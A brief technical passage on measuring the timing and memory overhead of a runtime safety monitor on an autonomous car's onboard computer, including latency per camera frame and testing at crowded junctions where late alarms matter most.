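Engineers need to measure the time and memory a monitor adds on the car's own computer, with all the other software running. They should compare the detector's and planner's response times with the monitor on and off, since a monitor that uses only 2% of a processor could still delay another program at a critical moment. They should also record the monitor's longest computing time, its peak memory use, and the delay between each camera image and the monitor's verdict on it.

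The test drives should include crowded junctions because, with nested quantifiers, most late verdicts are likely to come in scenes with many objects, where a late alarm could do the most harm. A monitor that finishes on time in 99.9% of frames at 30 frames per second still misses the deadline 108 times an hour.
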